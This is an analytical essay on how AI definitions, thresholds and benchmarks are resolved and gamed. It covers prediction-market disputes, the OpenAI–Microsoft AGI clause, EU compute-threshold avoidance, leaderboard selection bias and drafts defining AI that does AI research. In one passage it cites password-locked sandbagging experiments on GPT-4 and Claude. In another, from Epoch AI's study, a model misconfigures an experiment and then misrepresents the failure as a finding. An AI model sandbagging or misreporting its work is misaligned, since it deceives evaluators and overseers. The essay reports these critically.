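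Metaculus and Manheim differ mainly when two readings of a question remain plausible. Metaculus will often leave the question unscored, while Manheim would choose the reading that fits the intent. His approach allows more questions to be scored, probably including more of the interesting ones. It is riskier when the person deciding has a stake in the outcome, because a claim about what the question's writer meant is hard to disprove.

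Late clarifications are a particular problem. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy later confirmed in a filing that it had sold some before the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that Polymarket added a note on 1 June that confirmation outside the market's time frame did not qualify, and that the token holders upheld No. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus instead uses the date of the event by default, even if conclusive evidence arrives later. Either policy can work if traders know it in advance.

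### What a rule costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow offers a way to decide how much to settle in advance. He separates the question of how detailed a law should be from the choice between a rule and a standard. "No vehicles in the park" is a crude rule, while a judge applying the standard "drive reasonably" may consider the weather, the traffic and the state of the tyres.

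A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to research cases that may never occur. A standard costs more to apply, because somebody has to work out what it requires each time. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. After n uses, the total costs are

rule: 100 + n

standard: 10 + 5n

These are equal when 4n = 90, or n = 22.5, so the rule is cheaper from the 23rd use onwards.

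| Number of uses | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 15 |
| 10 | 110 | 60 |
| 22 | 122 | 120 |
| 23 | 123 | 125 |
| 100 | 200 | 510 |

This seems to favour standards for forecast questions, since a decider resolves each one only once. But *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also counts the costs to people who have to follow the law. For a forecast question, those people are everyone who has to work out what the text means before betting. If each of the 929 traders in the IMO market counts as one use, the rule costs 1,029 and the standard 4,655. A question that attracts many traders therefore deserves careful drafting even if it is asked only once.

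Precedent, by contrast, favors standards. Suppose the first ruling under a standard settles every later case, so each later use adds only 1. The total is then 10 + 5 + (n − 1), or 14 + n, which is always less than the rule's 100 + n. Courts make "drive reasonably" predictable for drivers in roughly this way. This works only if later cases resemble the first and people know why the first was decided as it was.

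The simple calculation leaves out wrong verdicts. An unexpected event can make a rule give an absurd answer. If this happens once in 50 uses and does 200 worth of harm, it adds an average of 4 to the cost of each use. The rule then costs 5 per use, the same as the standard, and never recovers the extra cost of writing it. Bias can similarly raise the cost of a standard. If a decider with a stake in the outcome reaches a wrong verdict once in 25 uses, and each does the same harm, this adds an average of 8 per use and the standard costs 13. If no unexpected events affect the rule, it is then cheaper overall from the eighth use.

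Nobody has measured these quantities for AI definitions, so we can't use the calculations to choose a definition. They do show that surprise and bias can easily matter more than the costs of drafting and applying the text. AI produces many surprises, and the people best placed to judge it often work for the companies that build it.

### The clause that put a price on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended in some way on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI had defined AGI in its charter, and its board would decide when the company had reached it.

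This meant the board could end Microsoft's claim to future technology by deciding that a vague phrase applied, even though Microsoft was investing billions. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, which gave some protection against a purely commercial decision, but one party to the agreement was still making that decision.

In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is a very poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow system that made enough money from advertising could pass, while a far more intelligent one that OpenAI gave away might not. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only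 once OpenAI could pay them all they were due.

The $100 billion figure also left more discretion than it seems to. The reported test was whether the company's systems had the ability to generate that much. Judging that would have required someone to forecast sales, prices and competition, whereas an accountant could check whether the company had already made the money.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft in October of that year. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would expire after 2030 in any case. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. The new terms gave a more neutral party a say in the decision and reduced how much Microsoft could lose from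 it.

The announcement did not say who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need. The panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so a neutral panel could block a premature claim but could not stop OpenAI from delaying one.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later they dropped the link to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

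The companies had tried to improve both the indicator and the choice of who would decide, but they then replaced both with a date and an amount of money. It is much easier to settle whether 2030 has ended than whether a system is generally intelligent, which people can dispute for decades. OpenAI's reasons for the change included "certainty" and "greater predictability". Presumably neither company wanted billions of dollars to depend on someone's judgment of AGI, even an independent expert's.

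The history does not prove that an expert panel would have failed, because OpenAI did not declare AGI in the six months that the panel arrangement lasted, and the panel had no claim to verify. The companies may also have dropped the clause mainly to get other terms in the April agreement, which let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider and ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. They have not published the full contracts.

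Brockman announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, four months after the change, when his saying so could not affect any payment to Microsoft. Under the October terms, lawyers might have argued over whether his personal opinion counted as a declaration.

### When discretion helps and when it hurts

Discretion is most useful for cases that the drafter did not foresee. Polymarket ran a market on whether Anthropic would release "Claude 5" by 12 June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The rules, as Struct reproduces them, accepted a product named exactly "Claude 5" or one that people recognised as a successor to Claude 4. "Recognised" is a small standard inside a rule, and it covered the unexpected name clearly enough that Yes traded at 99.9 cents. The rules also strictly defined a public release, so voters had little room to invent a different test.

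A decider with no stake in the outcome is much better than a clever one with a large stake. Disinterested deciders, such as Metaculus administrators and outside experts, can make mistakes, but their mistakes should not consistently favour one side. If no disinterested decider is available, published reasons are the next best protection, because others can check whether the decider treated similar cases alike. Published reasons also make precedent more useful.

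In 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market's volume was $242 million and that the result changed from Yes to No after nine days of disputes. Token holders had already voted in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. The No result was consistent with that decision, and traders who knew about it had an advantage. But a token vote gives a result without a single agreed explanation, so traders could not be sure which features of the May outfit had mattered.

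One-off verdicts lack even this much guidance. Someone may decide only once whether OpenAI has reached AGI, with no earlier ruling to follow and no later one in which to correct a mistake. People who will never judge another case also have less reputation to lose. The expert panel in the October 2025 agreement was in this position, and it would have been deciding under pressure from two of the world's richest companies.

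Discretion damages a forecast most when people have to predict the judge's decision instead of the event. Struct shows the rules of a Polymarket market on whether OpenAI, or an "official representative" of the company, would announce by the end of 2026 that it had created AGI. Brockman was surely an official representative when he spoke at OpenAI's briefing, but the UMA token holders who vote on the outcome could reasonably disagree about whether his personal view was an announcement. A trader who had studied Astra for months would have no advantage on that point over one who had studied how the largest token holders usually vote.

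## Gaming: changing the verdict without changing the thing

Gaming means changing the verdict without changing what the definition was meant to track. A trader, for example, can try to change the result of a bet instead of predicting it. In April 2026 some Polymarket users won bets on sudden jumps in the temperature in Paris, and the French weather service suspected that someone had tampered with its sensor. Heating a sensor would raise the recorded temperature without making the city warmer.

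A definition can also fail without anyone trying to exploit it, as when the nationalisation of Ford settles a question about AI labs. Better wording would fix that, but it is less effective against gaming, because someone who wants a particular verdict will look for another gap in the new wording.

People can interfere in four places:

| What they change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
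| The object | Chrysler designed a small car to count as a light truck | How people use the car |
| The measurement | Meta privately tested 27 models on a leaderboard before a release | How good each model is |
| The source | Someone edited a map that Polymarket used to settle bets on a war | Who controls the territory |
| The definition | A lobbying paper asked the EU to raise its compute threshold tenfold | The models and their risks |

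### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim, who wrote about the intent of forecast questions, and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law. A school that judges its teachers by their pupils' exam results could run into all of them:

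- Regressional: the teacher with the best results is probably good, but probably also had a lucky year.
- Extremal: results track learning over the usual range, but the very highest may come from classes that did nothing except practise old exams.
- Causal: giving every pupil ten extra marks raises the results and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: a teacher who wants a bonus leaks the questions.

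Publishing the best of many scores is mainly a regressional case of Goodhart's law. Heating a thermometer is a causal case, and so is cutting a model's training compute by a method that leaves its abilities intact. The compute case is also partly extremal, because the link between compute and ability was observed in conventionally trained models and may not hold for a model designed to need little compute. Any of these becomes adversarial when someone does it to get the verdict they want. Lobbying fits Goodhart's law less well, because it can move the threshold while the indicator works as before.

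### Keeping a model under the line

Companies redesigned products to fit legal categories long before AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives two examples. Chrysler designed a 2001 car model to qualify for the lighter environmental rules on trucks. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that did not legally count as modified.

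An AI developer can similarly look for computation that a statute does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute several techniques save:

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times |
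| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20% to 76% |
| Extra inference | Lets the model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer | About 100 times |

Inference is the computation a model does when someone uses it, after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and a revoked American executive order both set thresholds for training but do not address inference.

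Suppose a model would normally take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Reducing that a hundredfold brings it to 3 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ operations and the developer now uses 1,000 times as many, each answer takes 10¹⁸. After about 300 million answers, the extra inference cancels out the savings in training. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so avoiding the threshold this way takes a lot of computation for a mass product. It takes much less for a company that wants a few thousand very good answers for its own research.

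*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that gains from extra inference level off, so a model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. It still treats inference as a serious threat to thresholds based on training compute.

### Little evidence of avoidance so far

There is only weak evidence that developers have changed their models because of a compute threshold. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies working around the AI Act, so they relied on examples involving cars and crops. The law was new then, but later evidence is hardly stronger.

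*Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, estimates that training the larger one took 4.6 × 10²³ operations and concludes that the Act's stricter duties do not apply. The developer was clearly counting operations, but the total was about 1/22 of the threshold, so the developer had no need to limit training to stay under it.

If many developers were avoiding the threshold, there should be a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ operations and a gap just above. Economists look for such clusters around tax thresholds. The same test is hard to apply to AI because several developers disclose too little for a direct estimate of compute, as Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains. Epoch AI estimated compute for those models from their performance. This method would hide avoidance because it would overestimate the compute of a model that was unusually capable for the little compute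 it used, perhaps placing it above the threshold.

Many developers seem willing to exceed the compute threshold anyway. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less compute. But DeepSeek reportedly had less computing power than its rivals, so it had good reason to economise regardless of European law. A low compute figure alone is therefore poor evidence of gaming.

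### When staying below the line is what the law intended

A developer who trains a smaller model to avoid the AI Act's extra duties may be obeying the law, like a driver who slows down to 50 because that is the speed limit.

A company might cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to 9 × 10²⁴. If it does this by training on less text, the model will probably be somewhat less capable, and the threshold will have discouraged a slightly riskier model. If it instead distils a larger model to get the ability it originally wanted, the risk is unchanged but the presumption no longer applies. Both versions use the same compute, so a regulator would have to test their capabilities to tell them apart.

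Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and benefit the company. The second condition is the hardest to judge, because the AI Act is supposed to promote innovation as well as safety, and learning to train good models cheaply is innovation. Yew and colleagues also accept that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful inventions.

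The EU's Act handles this better than California's because a model below the threshold can still qualify through its capabilities, regardless of why its developer stopped there. This may matter less in practice than it should. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will work as the actual cutoff because it is so unclear how the rest of the definition applies.

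### Catching what the number misses

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is the most direct countermeasure. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using it on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Under the Commission's guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. This power leaves developers uncertain whether their models will be designated, and the Commission needs staff who can test models and defend its decisions in court.

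Legislators can also count the computation a developer saves by reusing a model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose allowing for a saving of up to ten times. At the full factor, a reused model that took 2 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But so would every harmless reused model that took more than 10²⁴. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so legislators who adopted the factor would be applying a rough estimate to a threshold that is already rough.

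A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, requires officials to disregard steps taken mainly to escape a duty. It covers tricks nobody has thought of yet. But officials have to prove the purpose, and a developer that made its training cheaper can always say it wanted to save money.

Using several indicators helps only if the law combines them well. If the law covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, a developer can avoid it by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold is enough, avoiding the law is harder, but it covers more models that pose little risk.

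### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its answers about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43.

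This can inflate a score even if every version is equally good. A measured score is the true score plus some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. Let σ be the standard deviation of that luck, and Φ(z) the probability that one version's luck is below z standard deviations. The probability that all ten versions are below z is

Φ(z)¹⁰

This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, or z = 1.50, so the best of ten equal versions has an even chance of scoring at least 1.5σ above its true score. On average, it scores 1.54σ above.

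Suppose a version faces equally strong opponents whose scores are accurately known, and there are no ties. Then σ is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equal versions tested | Average gain of the best | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points | 10 points |
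| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

### How the operators replied

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also pointed out, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. But a company that publishes only its best result exploits luck within that margin.

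The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions added about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for testing only ten. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fairly close to the 14 in the table.

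For luck alone to add 50 points with 20 versions, the random error in each score would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, which corresponds to fewer than 200 votes per version. The simulation makes more sense if voters also like some versions more than others. Choosing the best one is then partly legitimate, and LMArena said that helping providers find their best models is good. If true differences and luck have the same spread, half of the winner's expected lead reflects voters' preference for it.

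Even a real lead on Arena may not mean a better model. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their models' training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this gain doesn't carry over directly to Arena, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment does support the narrower worry that companies with more Arena data can tune their models to this kind of test. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the Arena data.

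Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena's smaller figure for the effect of luck alone is more convincing. But the researchers have the better argument about disclosure, because readers cannot correct for selection if they do not know how many versions a company tried.

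Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. They also report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, kept this secret until it released its o3 model, and agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This gave OpenAI an opportunity to game the test, but isn't evidence that it did.

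When a high score brings legal duties, developers have an incentive to score low. They might report only the benchmarks on which their models do badly, or train the models to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to perform at chosen levels on a benchmark, depending on a password. They compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions during tests.

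### Hidden questions and fresh votes

Hidden test questions are harder to train on, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. A company can also see hidden questions once the test sends them to its servers. On Arena, a provider that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt the model receives.

To reduce selection bias, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Companies would lose some secrecy about unreleased models. The limit alone would not remove the bias, because the highest score among three equally good versions would still be inflated by 0.85σ on average.

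If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena instead planned to label its model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes dilute the luck, but if Arena pools them with 3,000 votes from the selection stage, three fifths of the luck remains when the label comes off, or about 9 of the 14 points in the table's last row. Counting only fresh votes would remove the bias completely, but it would slow the ranking and exclude thousands of volunteers' votes from it.

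### Interfering with the source

The Paris bets depended on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that bettors won on two unexpected spikes in the sensor's readings in April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), technicians inspected the station before the weather service, Météo-France, complained to the airport police. NPR (2026) reports that one trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People on online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but the authorities were still investigating in late April.

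Polymarket traders had bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a Ukrainian town, and the market relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that in November 2025 a Russian advance appeared on the map, the bet resolved, and the advance then disappeared. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but did not mention betting. According to Responsible Statecraft, a member of ISW's staff apparently made the edit. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a motive.

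The wording of these markets made a brief edit valuable. The rules of a similar market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, counted an intersection as captured if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline, and ignored any later loss of control. Ignoring later losses makes sense for a real battle, in which a town can change hands twice, but it also means that a false edit could count as a capture even if it were corrected within hours.

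A backup source would not necessarily have helped. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30* allowed the use of DeepStateMap, a Ukrainian map, if ISW's was unavailable, but during the incident ISW's map was available and wrong. To protect against tampering, the rules would have to require the two maps to match from the start. Even without tampering, maps of a war often differ for a day or two, so more questions would resolve late or not at all.

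Backup sources may also object to being used. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that the makers of DeepStateMap protested against the use of their data for gambling. Polymarket users had staked almost $100 million on the war at that time. Naming an organisation as a source gives bettors a financial reason to pressure or bribe its staff, whether or not it agreed to take part.

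An easier safeguard is for a market to accept only final maps from ISW, which now puts a note on its map while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. For temperatures, the rules could use the median of three stations, so a cheat would need to heat two of them. Waiting for final maps would mean traders are paid a little later, and using the median would mean they bet on a slightly different quantity from the official airport temperature.

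### Rewriting the definition

A company can also ask for different wording without changing its model, the test or the source. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, ideally before the duties began that August. Under the higher threshold, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

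Asking for this change is not necessarily gaming. The paper argued that the old threshold covered models less capable than those legislators had meant to cover, and Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had also called for an update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the training compute of leading systems doubles about every six months. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

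Some of the paper's other requests would have made the definition easier to escape. One was that developers stop counting the computation used to produce artificial training data, because they cannot tell how much of that data ends up in the final training run. This difficulty is real, but leaving the computation out would make distillation a better way around the threshold.

The paper also proposed a capability test as an "optional alternative" to compute. Given the choice, a developer would pick whichever had the less burdensome result, much as a company on Chatbot Arena publishes its best score.

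A third request concerned models that developers derive from a model already subject to the strict rules. A draft code exempted a derived model from repeating some safety work if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks. The paper proposed requiring this in only a majority of benchmark categories, rather than on all benchmarks, and suggested six categories, including autonomy and software engineering. A derived model could then improve greatly in those two, stay level in the other four, and still meet this condition.

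The paper's best objection was to adding the computation used for later modifications to the base model's total. It warned that a developer just below the threshold might skip a small safety improvement to avoid crossing it. This is an interested party's prediction, not a reported case, but the incentive is plausible. An exemption for pure safety work would remove that incentive, but would lead to arguments about which changes are purely for safety.

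Reinterpreting the words after an event can have the same effect as amending them, as in the dispute over OpenAI's reading of "long-range autonomy". The usual protection is to publish interpretations in advance and apply any change only to future cases. This prevents a company or a trader from getting new wording for a case already under way, but it also means that even a mistake obvious to everyone involved has to stand until the next case.

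## One concept drafted four ways: AI that does AI research

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI used the term to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

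An intern works under direction, so the announcement doesn't settle whether AI can do AI research without a person, which is the question that worries most people. The claim that it can is too vague to check because it doesn't specify what counts as research, how much of it the AI has to do, or how often it has to succeed.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, studied tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The results cover only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

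A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimated how often agents finished with no intervention at all:

| Tasks | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
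| Monitoring training runs | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison with March and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The tasks were also not a random sample of AI research, because people chose which ones to hand over. According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

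### Four drafts

The drafts below are illustrations that nobody has adopted. Each has six clauses, which give, in order, the indicator, the threshold, the test conditions, the decider, the rule for unforeseen cases and the procedure for revision.

A statutory trigger might require a developer to let outside auditors monitor its research agents:

1. The Office shall measure the share of a developer's research tasks that AI agents complete without human intervention. A research task is a piece of work on designing, training or testing AI models that would take a qualified person two to eight hours.
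2. The duties apply if this share is at least 50% in any calendar quarter.
3. The Office shall draw 1,000 tasks at random from all the developer's research work, including tasks that nobody gave to an agent. A task with an unclear outcome counts as not completed.
4. An auditor whom the Office appoints shall judge each task. The Office shall publish its decision with reasons, and the developer may appeal to a court.
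5. The Office may apply the duties to a developer below 50% if it shows that AI agents direct most of the developer's research.
6. The Office may change the percentage once a year, after public consultation, for quarters that begin at least six months later.

A capability threshold would go in a developer's safety framework and trigger its strictest safeguards. The existing frameworks use phrases such as "fully automated AI research", so this draft mainly fills in what those leave out:

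1. We assess whether the model can take a research project from a one-paragraph goal to a finding that we would use in training our next model.
2. The model crosses the threshold if it does this about as reliably as a strong team of our own researchers.
3. We test it on at least ten projects, with our best harness, as much computing power as a team would get, and no human help after we state the goal.
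4. A panel of five people, three of them from outside the company, decides by majority and publishes its reasons.
5. If the panel cannot reach a decision, we apply the safeguards until it can.
6. We publish any change 60 days in advance and never apply it to a model that we have begun to test.

The benchmark borrows its six phases of research from a classification by Epoch AI, which OpenAI also used in September:

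1. The score is the share of 120 tasks that a model completes. We take 20 real tasks from each phase: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.
2. A model passes if it completes at least 80% of all tasks and at least 60% in every phase.
3. The model gets one attempt at each task, no human help, and the same budget as the person who originally did the work. We publish the harness with the score.
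4. Two researchers, who do not know whether a person or a model did the work, judge whether they would accept it without changes. A third breaks ties.
5. If a task turns out to be faulty, we remove it and recalculate every model's score.
6. We replace the tasks each year under a new version number and retest at least five older models on the new set.

The forecast question asks, "Will OpenAI report before 1 January 2027 that its agents completed at least 40% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention?" Its criteria follow the usual drafting advice to name a source and plan for its failure:

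1. The indicator is the percentage that OpenAI publishes for any calendar month of 2026.
2. The question resolves Yes if that figure is 40% or more, and No if OpenAI publishes no such figure by the deadline.
3. OpenAI may choose the tasks and the method, but the figure must exclude tasks that needed human intervention.
4. The site's administrators decide from OpenAI's own report, and use news coverage only if the report is unavailable.
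5. If OpenAI gives a range, the midpoint counts. A figure that OpenAI withdraws before the deadline does not.
6. Administrators may clarify the text but may not change the percentage or the deadline once forecasting begins.

### What the drafts make of the evidence

| Draft | Verdict on OpenAI's reports | With another pass mark | With another mix of tasks | With another judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
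| Statutory trigger | No | Undecided at 25% | Could become yes if monitoring made up about half the tasks | Undecided if the auditor ignored brief human help |
| Capability threshold | No, on balance | Undecided if one success in ten projects were enough | Closer to yes if the projects were mostly monitoring | A panel that could not decide would trigger the safeguards |
| Benchmark | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
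| Forecast question | Yes | Still open at 50% | Still open for four-to-eight-hour tasks | Yes, for anyone who reads OpenAI's report |

Under the statute, the answer for October is a fairly firm no, even though OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had delegated. Tasks that nobody delegated count as not completed, so including them can only lower the share of tasks completed. That share cannot exceed 46% for the shorter tasks or 35% for the longer ones, as long as the auditor judges them as OpenAI did. With a pass mark of 25%, the answer would depend on how much work researchers delegate. If agents complete 46% of delegated tasks, researchers would have to delegate at least 54% of all tasks for the total to reach 25%.

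The capability threshold needs more judgment because it concerns whole projects. If a project required five consecutive four-to-eight-hour tasks, and an agent had a 35% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided about once in 200 attempts. Agents can notice a failure and try again, so the real chance is probably higher. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgment. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor. Most panels would probably say the threshold has not been met, but less confidently than a year earlier.

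The benchmark has no result because nobody has run it, and OpenAI's percentages can't substitute for one because they come from different tasks. The forecast question resolves Yes only because OpenAI published a number above 40%. That resolution does not prove that AI can do research without people.

### Moving the pass mark

As with METR's time horizons, agents can handle only shorter tasks when they must succeed more reliably. One projection that Naam criticises, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is 133 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data. This implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

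The pass mark for a single task also matters. Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing.

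A benchmark that averaged scores across grading items and set a pass mark of 60% would therefore have passed both models. Under the illustrative benchmark, which accepts only work that needs no changes, both would have scored zero on Epoch AI's tasks. The stricter rule better fits the claim that AI does research without a person, because a person would have to repair any work that needs changes.

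### Changing the mix of tasks

OpenAI's two task-specific rates show how much the mix can matter. Suppose research consisted only of monitoring training runs, at 79%, and writing serving code, at 25%. If a share w of the tasks is monitoring, the overall success rate is

25% + 54% × w

When none of the tasks are monitoring, the rate is 25%. It reaches 46% when monitoring makes up 39% of tasks. In this imaginary company, a change in what people delegate could produce almost the same rise as OpenAI reported from March to October, even if the agents didn't improve. When monitoring reaches 46% of tasks, the rate passes 50% and the statute could apply.

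Real research involves many more kinds of task. Better models surely explain some of OpenAI's rise, but delegation was also changing quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026.

Sampling from all research, as the statute does, prevents a developer from choosing only the tasks that agents do well. But it doesn't keep the mix of tasks constant, because automation changes what a company works on. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work that AI does a fairly useless measure for this reason. If agents make monitoring easy, a company may do ten times as much of it, and the automated share of its work will rise even if people still make every important decision.

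A fixed set of tasks avoids this. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned models. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so the mix of tasks cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment compares people who have AI help, so it cannot show what a model would do alone.

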